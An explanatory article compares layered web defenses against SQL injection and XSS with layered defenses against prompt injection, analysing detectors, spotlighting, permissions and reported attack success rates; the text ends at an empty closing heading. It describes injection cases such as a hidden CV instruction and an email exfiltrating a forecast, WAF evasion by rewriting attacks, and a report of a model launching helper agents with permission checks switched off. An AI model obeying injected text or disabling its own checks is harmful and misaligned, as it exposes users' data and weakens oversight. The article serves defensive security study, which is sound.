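# What the measured record of layered web defenses suggests about layered prompt injection defenses

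## Injection attacks and the layers built against them

An injection attack targets a program that mixes instructions with outside text. The attacker writes text that the program should only store, search or display, but the program carries out part of it as instructions. Web developers have dealt with two well-known forms, SQL injection and cross-site scripting (XSS), for more than twenty years. They defend against both in layers, so an attack that passes one layer may still fail at the next. Prompt injection is a newer form that targets applications built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini. Developers of these applications now use layered defenses too, and several of the new layers closely resemble the old ones. Whether the web's record is evidence about the new layers depends first on what each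 layer does and where it sits.

### The attacks

SQL is the language in which applications send commands to a database. In SQL injection, text supplied by a user runs as part of one of those commands. Suppose a shop's website looks up accounts by pasting whatever name a visitor types into the middle of a half-written command. A customer called O'Brien can break the page by accident, because the apostrophe closes the quotation early and the database treats the rest of the name as part of the command. An attacker does the same on purpose, with text that completes a valid command. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) traces the flaw to joining commands and user input into one string.

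Cross-site scripting happens in the browser. Picture a recipe site that prints readers' comments under each recipe. One reader posts a comment containing a line of script, the site copies it into the page unchanged, and every later visitor's browser runs it. In the harmless case a box pops up and says hello. But the browser treats the script as the site's own, so a hostile version can impersonate the visitor's account or steal private data, two of the harms in OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet*. (The name is a leftover from early versions of the attack, which mostly stole data across sites.)

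In prompt injection, text given to a language model makes it act against the wishes of its user or developer. An LLM application combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents the task needs into one prompt. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) explains that the model processes this prompt as a single stream without boundaries and cannot reliably tell the valid instructions from the rest. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks an LLM to score whether a CV meets the requirements for a job. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter never sees the line, but the model processes it and may act on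 it.

The CV is a case of indirect prompt injection, in which the text arrives inside a document, web page or email and its writer needs no access to the system. In direct prompt injection the attacker is the user. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe a customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to extract a large discount. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, put the distinction formally. The model's input is a context

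$$C = \langle s, u, d \rangle,$$

where *s* is the developer's system prompt, *u* is the user's message, and *d* is the set of data segments, such as retrieved documents and emails. The model should follow *s* and *u* and treat *d* purely as material. A direct attack places the attacker's text in *u*, an indirect one in some segment of *d*. A jailbreak is something else, although the two overlap: its target is the model's own safety training, and it needs no application's instructions to override.

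Hines and colleagues note that an indirect injection can be accidental, as when a model acts on instructions that somebody wrote for a human reader. They also note that a request to transfer fifty dollars is harmless when the user makes it but an attack when it appears in a stranger's document. Any layer that sees only the text therefore has trouble telling whether a request is an attack.

### The web layers

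Input filtering checks text as it enters the application and rejects anything that breaks the filter's rules. The strictest kind uses an allow-list, which accepts only listed values. A sort-order field, for example, might accept only "ascending" or "descending". Allow-lists suit fields with few valid values, but a surname or a comment can legitimately contain almost anything. OWASP also warns that text that has passed validation is not necessarily safe to paste into a command.

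Parameterized queries are used in the application's code, where it sends commands to the database. The developer fixes the command first, with a blank for the name, and passes the name separately. The database then looks for a customer with literally that name, whatever characters it contains, so it finds O'Brien's account and returns no match for the attacker's input.

Output encoding works later, when the application writes text into a page. It replaces characters that have a meaning in the page's code, such as angle brackets, with codes that the browser displays as plain characters. The browser then displays the script in the recipe comment as text instead of running it. The right encoding depends on where in the page the text goes, so OWASP tells developers to apply it as close as possible to the point of display.

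A web application firewall (WAF) sits in front of the whole application and blocks requests that look like attacks. It is appealing because a site can add one without changing the application. OWASP CRS's *CRS Documentation* covers a widely used free set of rules for these firewalls. The rules detect attacks generically, without special knowledge of the site they protect.

Content Security Policy (CSP) acts last, in the visitor's browser. The site sends a response header that lists which scripts and other resources the page may load or run, and the browser blocks the rest. A policy can approve a script by its address or by a nonce, an unguessable one-time value. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), the current draft of the standard, also describes CSP as a way to reduce an application's privileges.

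Databases also let administrators limit an account's privileges. If a website's database account can read one table and write to none, a successful SQL injection through that site cannot delete the customer records.

### The layers around a language model

A detector is a classifier or rule set that labels text as a likely prompt injection, usually before the model answers. Microsoft (2025) describes its Prompt Shields as a classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages. The label doesn't stop an attack unless the application acts on it, for example by blocking the text. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes how Gemini discards flagged emails or files and answers from the rest, or blocks the response if the detector has flagged everything.

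Spotlighting marks or encodes the untrusted text in a prompt so that the model can tell it from instructions. Hines and colleagues define three forms. Delimiting puts a marker before and after the untrusted text. Datamarking replaces the spaces in the text with a marker. Encoding converts the text to a format such as base64, which capable models can decode. In each form, the system prompt explains the marking or encoding and tells the model not to obey any instructions in that text.

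Output validation uses separate code to check the model's response or proposed action before it takes effect. Google, for example, strips external images and suspicious links from Gemini's answers. Images are a risk because the browser requests them from the server that hosts them, and the address in that request can carry private data out of the user's mailbox without a click.

Controls outside the model are rules in ordinary code that limit what the system can do, whatever the model outputs. Examples include narrow permissions and a confirmation step that the model cannot skip. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a central policy engine that governs user confirmation, the cleaning of web addresses, and which tools the assistant may use together. Roughly, output validation checks what the model has produced, while these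 controls limit in advance what the system can do, though one piece of code can do both.

Microsoft divides these layers into probabilistic and deterministic defenses. A probabilistic defense lowers the chance that an attack works, while a deterministic one guarantees that a particular attack will fail, even when the system includes an unpredictable model. Detectors and spotlighting are probabilistic. Permissions and blocked image links can be deterministic within the scope they were designed to cover.

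### One email through an assistant

In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a public contest around a simulated email assistant. One of its scenarios shows where the layers act. A user asks the assistant about the second-quarter budget. The assistant retrieves the ten most relevant emails from the mailbox and passes them to the model, which can write an answer and call a tool that sends email. One of the ten comes from an outsider and contains an instruction to send the quarter's profit forecast, which appears in one of the user's other emails, to an address the outsider chose.

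The outsider's email has to get past the ordinary spam filter and then rank high enough in the search for the assistant to retrieve it. The first prompt injection layer, the detector, then examines the retrieved text, and the application drops the email if the detector flags it. If the detector misses it, the next layer is spotlighting. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections (2025)* describes a version that inserts marks at regular intervals through the sender, subject and body, all fields that an outsider can control.

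The model now processes the question and the ten emails together. Even if it follows the outsider's instruction, no data has left yet, because it can only propose a call to the sending tool. The contest's defenses were limited to spotlighting and several kinds of detector, but a deployed assistant can add others. Output validation can check the proposed recipient against an allow-list of colleagues' addresses and remove any external image from the written answer. A confirmation screen can show the user the message and its destination before the assistant sends it, which helps if the user reads the screen.

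A stricter control would have acted before the assistant opened any email. In the plan-then-execute design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, the application fixes the list of actions as soon as the user makes the request. A question about a budget calls for a search and an answer, so the sending tool is unavailable for the rest of the task. If the user had asked for a reply to the outsider, the plan would have included sending, and the injected text could still have influenced the reply's contents.

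### Pairing the layers with their web counterparts

Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (*Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, 2026) map prompt injection to a group of known software weaknesses that includes XSS and SQL injection. To extend their mapping from attacks to defenses, one has to ask where each layer sits and what it does to the text or action that passes through it.

| Prompt injection layer | Closest web counterpart | What the two share | Where the pairing is loose |
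|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | WAF | Both look for signs of attack in incoming text, and neither repairs the component behind it. | A WAF looks for fragments of formal languages such as SQL. A detector has to label ordinary prose, where the same request can be legitimate or hostile depending on who wrote it. |
| Spotlighting | Output encoding | Both rewrite untrusted text so that the next component can treat it as data. | A browser's parsing rules make correctly encoded text inert. A model gets the mark as more text, and can still follow an instruction inside it. |
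| Output validation | CSP | Both act late and restrict what an injected instruction can load or contact. | Browsers enforce CSP in a standard way on web pages. Developers write their own output checks, which may also have to cover emails, files and tool calls. |
| Control outside the model: actions fixed in advance | Parameterized query | Both fix the structure of a command before untrusted text arrives. | The value in a query's blank stays a value. Text that enters a fixed plan can still change the content of a permitted message. |
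| Control outside the model: permissions | Restricted database account | Both cap the damage after an injection has worked. | A website's database account has a narrow, stable job. An assistant often works with the user's own access and gets a new task with each request. |

Pairing spotlighting with output encoding is the most misleading of these comparisons, because nothing in the model enforces the distinction that spotlighting marks. The two look similar, and one form of spotlighting is itself an encoding. David C goes further and argues that prompt injection differs in kind from SQL injection, because a language model, unlike a database, has no separation between commands and data to restore.

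Input filtering by allow-list has no row because it has no good counterpart for indirect injection. Nobody can list the permitted contents of an email. A narrow customer service chatbot can come close to listing the permitted requests, which helps against direct injection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues sketch one that accepts a request only if it resembles an entry on a prepared list. User confirmation also has no counterpart among the web layers, because none of them asks the visitor to confirm an action.

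### What layering is meant to achieve

A later layer matters only when an earlier one has failed. If the detector removes the outsider's email, the spotlighting, the recipient check and the confirmation screen are not needed. Web guidance has long recommended this apparent redundancy. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University advises developers to escape output as a second level of defense, even where an allow-list already bars the dangerous characters. W3C likewise presents CSP as a way to reduce the harm from an injection that has already happened, not as a replacement for input validation and output encoding. Microsoft assumes that some injections will succeed when it designs its assistants, and compares this approach to the operating system protections that keep attackers from exploiting a memory bug.

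How much a second layer adds is a question of conditional probability. Let *A* be the event that an attack gets past the first layer and *B* the event that it gets past the second. The chance that it gets past both is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A),$$

where the last term is the second layer's failure rate on the attacks that the first one missed. Take invented numbers: each layer, tested alone, lets through 10 attacks in 100. If the failures are unrelated, 1 attack in 100 gets past both. If the 10 attacks that slip past the first layer are so blandly worded that they slip past the second as well, all 10 get through and the second layer has added nothing. Two detectors trained on similar examples may well sit near the bad end of that range. A detector backed by a permission rule should do better, because the rule does not depend on how the attacker phrased anything.

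For the same reason, a late layer is hard to maintain. While the earlier layers hold, a broken later layer looks the same from the outside as a working one. CSP, for example, has a mode for testing a policy in which the browser reports violations but doesn't block them. A site left in that mode works normally for its visitors, and the lack of blocking does no harm until a script gets past the earlier layers.

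## Reading a bypass rate and deciding whether a web result carries over

A broken layer can appear to work for years, so most of the evidence about layers comes from researchers who looked for failures. Their reported percentages range from 0% to above 99%. Part of that spread reflects how good the layers are, but much of it is because the researchers counted different things. To compare a web result with a prompt injection result, a reader has to know what each percentage is a share of, and whether the web layer failed for a reason that could also apply to a language model.

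### What the percentage is a share of

In 2016 Lukas Weichselbaum and colleagues at Google surveyed the CSP policies in use across the web and looked for ways around them. The failure rate in their data depended on what they counted. An attacker could bypass 94.72% of the distinct policies, but only 51.05% of the strict ones, which lack the most obvious loopholes. Of the hosts that used CSP, 99.34% had a policy that gave no benefit against XSS.

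The figures for policies and hosts differ because many hosts can share one policy. Suppose 1,000 sites use ten policies, five sound and five flawed. One of the flawed policies is the default setting in a shop-building program, and 991 sites use it. Each of the other nine policies has one site. Half of the policies are flawed, but 995 of the 1,000 sites have a flawed policy.

The 51.05% is the most useful figure for a developer writing a careful policy, because it covers operators who avoided the obvious mistakes. The 99.34% better indicates how much protection CSP gave the web in 2016. None of the three figures is an attack success rate, because a site with a useless policy is still safe from XSS as long as it has no XSS flaw.

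A CSP bypass rate is the share of policies that have a hole, and an attacker who finds the hole can use it every time. Most prompt injection results are the share of attempts or test cases in which an attack worked. A language model's output varies from run to run, so the same email may fail on one run and succeed on the next. Because the two rates measure different things, it would be misleading to compare a 5% attack success rate with a 94.72% bypass rate and conclude that the model is about nineteen times safer.

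The denominator also differs between prompt injection tests. In November 2025, Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's tests) for its Claude Opus 4.5 model. In the browser test, the company counted only the attacks that the model encountered, because models take different routes through a website and some never open the page with the injection. If an agent opens 50 of 100 such pages and obeys the injection on five, its rate is 10% of the pages it opened but 5% of all the pages. The 10% rate is fairer for comparing models, though the 5% rate is closer to a user's actual exposure.

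A rate can also describe more than one model. Anthropic ran the prompt injection tests in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 with the fallback its customers get, which lets an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer a request that a blocking classifier flags. The resulting rate is the right one for someone buying the product, but it may not hold for someone who builds on the model without the fallback.

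### Fixed attacks, adaptive attacks and long campaigns

A static test uses a fixed set of attacks, chosen without regard to the defense. In an adaptive attack, the attacker watches how the defense behaves and revises the attack. Suppose a company tests its detector on 1,000 known injections and the detector catches 990. The next week the detector blocks an outsider's email, and the outsider rewords the message and sends it again. The company can't infer from the test's 1% miss rate how many rewordings the outsider will need to get through.

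Static tests dominated the field until recently. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compares eight earlier prompt injection benchmarks with its own and classes all eight as static. Anthropic warns in the Opus 4.5 card that such tests can give a false sense of security. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains that testers measured resistance to a known set of attacks and readers mistook it for resistance to attackers. The paper cites an October 2025 study of twelve defenses. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks raised those rates above 90%.

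A static result is still useful as a lower bound. If 20% of old, public attacks work against an assistant, a determined attacker will do at least that well. An adaptive test usually gives a higher rate, but this is also a lower bound, because a better attacker may exist than the one the testers hired or built. High rates are therefore easier to interpret than low ones. A high rate shows that attacks work, while a low rate may only mean that the testers failed to find better attacks.

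Adaptive attacks vary greatly in how much effort goes into them. Narisetty and colleagues used one hand-written template in their test of a permission system, and they note that a stronger, optimized attack has not been tried. The security firm Gray Swan sells a tool called Shade that combines automated search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers, and improves as it runs. Both tests count as adaptive, but a low bypass rate against Shade is much better evidence that a defense works.

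A bypass rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker makes. Anthropic used Shade on models that operate a computer through its graphical interface. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in extended thinking mode, in which the model reasons at greater length before it acts, Anthropic's safeguards cut the success rate of a single attempt from 14.2% to 9.1%. With 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 85.7% of cases without safeguards and in 92.9% with them.

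The safeguards probably didn't help the attacker. Every 200-attempt percentage in that test is a multiple of one fourteenth, which suggests that Anthropic used 14 scenarios, so the rise from 85.7% to 92.9% would be a difference of one scenario. For Sonnet, the safeguards made single attempts less successful but had no visible effect over 200 attempts. They did better with Opus 4.5 in its standard mode, where the 200-attempt rate fell from 28.6% to 14.3%, which would be a drop from four scenarios to two.

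Real campaigns can be harder for attackers than these tests. David C expects attackers to need practice and advises operators to log tool calls and investigate failed ones, which may be the early stages of an attack. A test that allows 200 attempts usually assumes that nobody is watching. That assumption is too pessimistic for an application with good monitoring, but about right if attackers can buy the same product and practice on their own account.

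### A worked example: one attempt, ten and a hundred

Narisetty and colleagues quote three attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5: 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at a hundred. They present these rates as evidence that the defense's chance of failure approaches certainty as the attacker keeps trying, a claim we can check with simple arithmetic.

If every attempt had the same chance *p* of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

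$$S(k) = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

With *p* = 0.047, the formula gives about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6%, which is slightly lower, and 63.0%, which is far lower. After a hundred attempts, 37 cases in 100 had still not been bypassed, but fewer than one would remain if the attempts were independent.

The likeliest explanation is that the cases differ. An average of 4.7% can hide some cases in which the attack often works and others in which it almost never does. The easy cases fall early, and later attempts go mostly into the hard ones. As a rough check, suppose that a share *h* of the cases never falls and that the rest fall with chance *q* at each attempt:

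$$S(k) = (1 - h)\left[1 - (1 - q)^k\right].$$

Setting *h* to 0.37 and *q* to 0.075 reproduces the rates at one and a hundred attempts and gives a prediction of 34% at ten, almost exactly what the testers found. This doesn't prove that 37% of the cases are immune, because a case that falls once in 1,000 attempts would have about a 90% chance of surviving a hundred. A longer campaign might well break some of them.

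A defender next needs to find out which cases held. If the hard cases were the ones where the attacker wanted a bank transfer and the easy ones only produced a silly reply, 63% would overstate the danger. Even 4.7% would be alarming if the bank transfers were the easy cases. An attacker who can choose the target will also go for the easy cases, and can try many people at once. In the 2026 card, Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes.

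In Anthropic's own card, the test with one, ten and a hundred attempts is Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which covers tool use. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* also credits the three figures to a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks. Narisetty and colleagues instead attribute them to Shade's attacks on coding agents, and VentureBeat likewise labeled the 4.7% as a coding result. But the Shade coding test in Anthropic's card covers only one attempt and 200 attempts, and its rates for Opus 4.5 are much lower: 0.3% and 10.0% with extended thinking, and 0.7% and 17.5% without.

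Gray Swan collected the ART attacks from a contest in which thousands of expert testers refined them against leading models, and kept those that worked on several models. The benchmark reuses that selection, so the 63.0% comes from a fixed set of unusually strong attacks, and the cases that held withstood that set. Shade, which does adapt its attacks, shows an even larger gap between the predicted and measured rates. If attempts were independent, its 0.7% at one attempt would rise to about 75% at 200, but Anthropic measured 17.5%.

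These results are dated, because Opus 4.5 is a year old and the benchmark has changed. The reference page *Gray Swan*, from a set of notes on the later model Claude Mythos Preview, records that Gray Swan and Anthropic found and corrected errors in how ART graded attacks. Older ART figures may therefore not be comparable with newer ones, even where the benchmark has the same name.

### Newer figures

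The rates for 2026 models come from their developers' own system cards. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 and, in a later article, Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* compares Opus 4.8 with Opus 5, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's figures from August 2026.

| Model | Test | What the rate covers | Attack success rate |
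|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, extended thinking | One attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, extended thinking | 200 attempts | 78.6%; 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, against Shade | One attempt | 7.03%; 2.09% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general benchmark | 15 attempts | 5.5% |
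| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general benchmark | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks from OpenAI's automated attacker | Share of attempts | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks | Average share of attempts | 3.77% |

The rates in the two OpenAI rows differ by a factor of about 75, although both are for the same model. Somebody judging an email assistant needs the indirect figure. OpenAI's two smaller variants, Terra and Luna, scored 3.32% and 2.94% on the indirect tests. TechRepublic points out that these figures are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments. The chance of a breach in a real product also depends on how many attacks arrive and what the product lets the model do.

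On the coding test in the table, Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had a rate of 0.3% at one attempt, Opus 4.6 had 0% even after 200 attempts, and Opus 4.8 had 7.03%. The rise could mean that Opus 4.8 is the weakest of the three models or that it faced a stronger attacker. When Opus 4.5 with extended thinking reached 0% on the computer-use test, Anthropic announced that it would develop stronger attacks for that setting. The only way to tell which explanation is right is to run the same attack against Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% on Gray Swan's benchmark is more informative because it compares two models on the same test.

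Even the 2.0% is hard to compare with Opus 4.5's 4.7%, because the 2.0% allows 15 attempts and the 4.7% allows only one. The 2.0% would correspond to about 0.13% per attempt if the attempts were independent, and to 2.0% per attempt if extra attempts added nothing. The true average lies between these, so it is below 4.7%, but the two benchmarks also use different attacks.

Zero successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios is a strong result. But even if the scenarios were a random sample of everything a browser agent might meet, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. Attackers don't choose scenarios at random, so this bound is of little use for predicting how often someone who searches for a weakness would succeed.

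Anthropic released a later model, Fable 5.1, in September 2026 and described it as its most robust yet on the external benchmark for indirect injection. That would put it below Opus 5's 2.0% if Gray Swan kept the test the same. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card for November's successor, which has a section on prompt injection. At this pace, any figure more than a few months old describes a model many customers have already replaced.

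### The argument that prompt injection is a different problem

A well-measured web result may still not apply to a language model. David C argues that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection is dangerous.

Three older attacks, SQL injection, XSS and buffer overflows (which write past the end of an area of memory), all get a system to run data as an instruction. But in each case the machine processes data and instructions differently. Narisetty and colleagues explain this difference in terms of grammar. SQL has a grammar, so a parser can tell the structure of a command from the values in it.

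Because that difference exists, developers can enforce it, as they do for SQL with parameterized queries. This fixes the root of the problem and doesn't depend on recognizing attacks.

A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text so far, and it does this in the same way for the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV. Detectors, spotlighting and training a model to rank instructions above data all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C concludes that developers may never fully fix prompt injection in the way they fixed SQL injection.

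David C recommends treating the model as a confused deputy, the security term for a program that an outsider can trick into using privileges the outsider lacks. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so the advice is to limit the damage instead. One rule, which David C credits to an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, lowers the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have only a stranger's access. If an organization can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

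The weakest step is the inference from "no built-in distinction" to "no full fix". Computer memory once had the same problem, since code and data are both bytes. Engineers dealt with it by adding a distinction to the hardware, such as marking some areas of memory as non-executable, and David C mentions a related feature of ARM processors. Perhaps someone could build a model with a comparable distinction.

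But a processor can be barred from executing a photograph without making the photograph less useful, while an assistant can't summarize an email unless the email's words influence what it writes. A mark on the email would therefore have to allow some kinds of influence and block others, and nobody has a formal rule for telling them apart in ordinary language.

Training might still teach a model to separate instructions from data well enough in practice. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues in which neither prompting nor extra training reliably produced a usable separation. The Opus 5 results suggest that developers have since made a lot of progress, at least on the attacks tested. That progress is compatible with David C's position, which is about guarantees. An attack success rate of one in 10,000 attempts is a great improvement for most users, but may still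 be too high for a system that pays invoices.

### The reply that all these attacks share one fault

Other writers emphasize the resemblance. The security writer Bruce Schneier, whom Narisetty and colleagues quote, places the mixing of data with commands "at the root of many of our computer security vulnerabilities". Willison likened prompt injection to SQL injection when he named it in 2022. Singh and colleagues go further, writing that web attacks and attacks on language models follow the same underlying mechanisms.

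Narisetty and colleagues compare prompt injection with buffer overflows, SQL injection and XSS, which each arose where one channel carried both control and data. Developers eventually dealt with those three by changing the structure of the system, with non-executable memory for buffer overflows, parameterized queries for SQL injection, and output encoding with CSP for XSS. Better recognition of hostile input did not solve any of them. Their table lists the fix for prompt injection as "open".

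The two camps disagree less than the headlines suggest. David C describes the same fault at the start of the post, and Narisetty and colleagues accept that the old repair can't be made inside the model, because natural language has no grammar that would allow it. Both recommend ordinary code around the model to limit its actions. They disagree about how useful the shared cause is as a guide to the fix.

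Failures of web defenses carry over to prompt injection more readily than successes. If filters missed SQL injection because attackers could always find another wording, there is reason to expect prompt filters to fail in the same way. Parameterized queries succeeded because of a property of databases that models lack, so their success supports prompt injection defenses only where a developer can recreate that property outside the model, for example by fixing the list of permitted actions before the model reads any email.

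### Three tests for carrying a web result over

Not every web failure carries over, though. It depends on why the web layer failed, and three causes account for much of the record.

If a web filter failed because its inputs are unbounded, the failure is relevant to any prompt injection layer that judges free text, above all a detector. A filter that lists bad inputs has to cover every form an attack can take. SQL already allows many ways to write one command, and ordinary language allows far more. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases because an attacker can rephrase without end. The failure is much less relevant to a check on an email's recipient, which compares one address with a short allow-list. Even for a detector, the bypass rate itself doesn't carry over, because a trained classifier can catch new wordings that a list of fixed patterns would usually miss.

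A bypass may work because two programs interpret the same input differently. A firewall may decode a request one way and the application behind it another, so the firewall approves a different version from the one the application processes. Better rules won't help until both decode the request the same way. A language model application has the same weakness if its detector checks only the visible text of an email while the model also gets the hidden text, or if the detector gets a shortened version. A buyer can ask the vendor whether the detector receives exactly what the model receives.

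A small detector may miss a meaning that a larger model picks up, even when both receive identical input. Using the large model as its own detector would narrow that gap, but Narisetty and colleagues point out that a model that screens for injections is itself open to injection. Web results about programs that interpret the same input differently have little relevance to a layer where only one program reads the input, as when ordinary code removes every external image from an answer before anything displays it.

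If a web defense failed because operators set it up wrongly, the result should carry over wherever the new layer requires similar work, since this kind of failure depends more on people and defaults than on SQL or browsers. Among all distinct CSP policies, 94.72% had holes, and even among strict ones 51.05% did. The gap hints at how much careless settings can matter. Controls outside the model also need somebody to write permissions, label sources and keep exceptions short. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of FIDES, a system that tracks which data an assistant may trust. Its deployed form treats text as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

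Language models add a kind of setup error that the web record doesn't contain. While monitoring its own use of Claude Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, Anthropic found very rare cases in which the model started helper agents with their permission checks switched off. The company reports that these and some related workarounds made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and that the model was trying to finish the user's task. Web applications don't normally reconfigure their own firewalls, so the web's rate of setup errors may underestimate the rate for agents that can change their own settings.

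A single web result can mix all three causes. In a hypothetical test, 30 of 100 attacks get past a shop's firewall: 12 used wording that the rules didn't cover, 10 exploited a difference in decoding, and 8 passed because the operator had left the firewall in a log-only mode. Someone judging a detector for an email assistant shouldn't use 30% as a forecast. The attacks with uncovered wording are a reason to demand an adaptive test. The decoding attacks matter if the detector and the model receive different text, and the log-only failures matter if the detector also has such a mode and nobody checks whether it is on.

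## What firewalls and browser filters stopped on the web

Attackers have bypassed web application firewalls by wording attacks in ways the rules didn't cover, by exploiting differences in how the firewall and the application decode input, and by taking advantage of setup errors. These firewalls have also stopped a great many ordinary attacks. Both the bypasses and the blocked attacks are relevant to prompt injection detectors.

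### How a firewall decides

Most WAFs look for signatures, which are patterns that match pieces of known attacks. A signature for SQL injection might match a fragment of a database command in a field meant for a name. OWASP's Core Rule Set (CRS) is a collection of signatures. *ModSec-AdvLearn* (Floris, Scano and colleagues, 2023) lists Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare among the companies whose commercial firewalls use it.

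One match can be weak evidence, so the CRS adds up the points of all the rules that match a request, and the firewall blocks the request if the total reaches a threshold, normally 5. Each rule is worth 2 to 5 points, depending on how severe its designers judged the attack to be. One match on a rule of the highest severity is therefore enough to block a request, but matches on two rules of the lowest severity total only 4, so the request passes.

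A separate setting, the paranoia level, controls how many rules run. Each of the four levels includes all the rules of the levels below it. *ModSec-Learn* (Scano, Floris and colleagues, 2024) counts 20 active rules against SQL injection at level 1, 51 at level 2, 58 at level 3 and 60 at level 4. According to OWASP CRS's *Working with Paranoia Levels* (2021), the level 1 rules hardly ever cause a false alarm, while level 4 detects almost every possible attack but also flags a lot of legitimate traffic.

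Stricter rules cause more false alarms because they match on weaker evidence. Suppose a furniture shop's customer writes, "I'll select a table from the catalog, and you can drop it off on Friday." Several of these words are also SQL keywords. A strict rule may match on a few suspicious words or characters, while a more lenient one matches only text that is closer to a working command. The shop can add an exclusion that switches the strict rule off for that field. The customer's message then gets through, but so does any attack on that field that only the excluded rule would have caught.

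### Detection and false alarms at the four levels

Floris and colleagues tested every level of CRS version 4.0.0 against SQL injection, using the open-source firewall ModSecurity. They used two sets of examples, one of which took its harmless requests from real web traffic. A program generated the harmless requests in the other set from a restricted SQL grammar, so even these were database commands, which few websites receive from visitors.

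At each level, the researchers set the firewall's threshold to block 1% of the harmless requests, then measured the share of attacks it caught. They also ran an adaptive test, in which a tool called WAF-A-MoLE rewrote each attack without changing what it did, sent the new versions to the firewall, and kept the changes that lowered the score. The tool could make up to 2,000 queries per attack.

| Paranoia level | Real traffic: original attacks caught | Real traffic: adaptive attacks caught | Generated SQL: original attacks caught | Generated SQL: adaptive attacks caught |
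|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.8% | 59.5% | 63.9% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 42.1% | 66.8% | 45.9% |
| 3 | 75.7% | 31.1% | 61.0% | 39.1% |
| 4 | 75.7% | 30.9% | 61.0% | 39.1% |

On real traffic, the stricter levels caught fewer attacks because the threshold had to be raised to limit false alarms. Level 4 includes every level 1 rule, so with a fixed threshold it would catch at least as many attacks, but the added rules also give points to harmless requests. If the furniture customer's message scores 0 at level 1 and 13 at level 4, the shop has to raise its threshold above 13 to let the message through, and an attack that scores 10 then also passes. An operator who can tolerate more false alarms, or has time to write exclusions, would get better results from the higher levels than the table shows.

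Even 1% is a high false alarm rate for a busy site. With a million legitimate requests a day, the firewall would block 10,000 of them. If the site also received 1,000 attacks, level 1 would catch about 928, and more than nine in ten of the blocked requests would be harmless.

The adaptive results are worse at every level and on both sets. WAF-A-MoLE had access to the firewall's score as well as whether the request passed, and an outsider attacking a live site usually can't see that score. An attacker can get it for the CRS, though, because the rules and ModSecurity are both free to install and practice on.

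Scano and colleagues, in an earlier test by much the same group, measured detection rates of 92.5% at level 1 and 68.6% at level 4, again with 1% false alarms. *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026) used Burp, a standard security scanner, to send 901 SQL injection inputs to a practice application. ModSecurity caught 792 of them (87.9%) at level 1. Across these tests, detection by the same rule set at its default level ranged from 63.9% on generated SQL to 92.5% in the test by Scano and colleagues, so a rate means little without a description of the test set.

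The CRS misses some attacks because of how it weights its rules. Floris and colleagues kept the rules but used machine learning to set the points for each one. On real traffic, with false alarms still at 1%, detection at level 4 rose from 75.7% to more than 99%. After they also trained on rewritten attacks, the best model caught 98.4% of adaptive attacks on real traffic, but no model caught more than 84.9% on the generated set. WAF-A-MoLE rewrote the attacks for both training and testing. Although it generated new attacks against each trained model, an attacker who rewrites SQL in other ways might do better.

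A firewall can also learn what normal input looks like and block everything else. *WAPP* (2026) builds such an allow-list from a site's live traffic. Because an attacker could try to teach it bad values, it ignores requests that the signature rules flag and requires evidence from several sources over at least 12 hours. Like ordinary allow-lists, this approach suits order numbers better than free-text comments.

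### When the firewall and the application disagree

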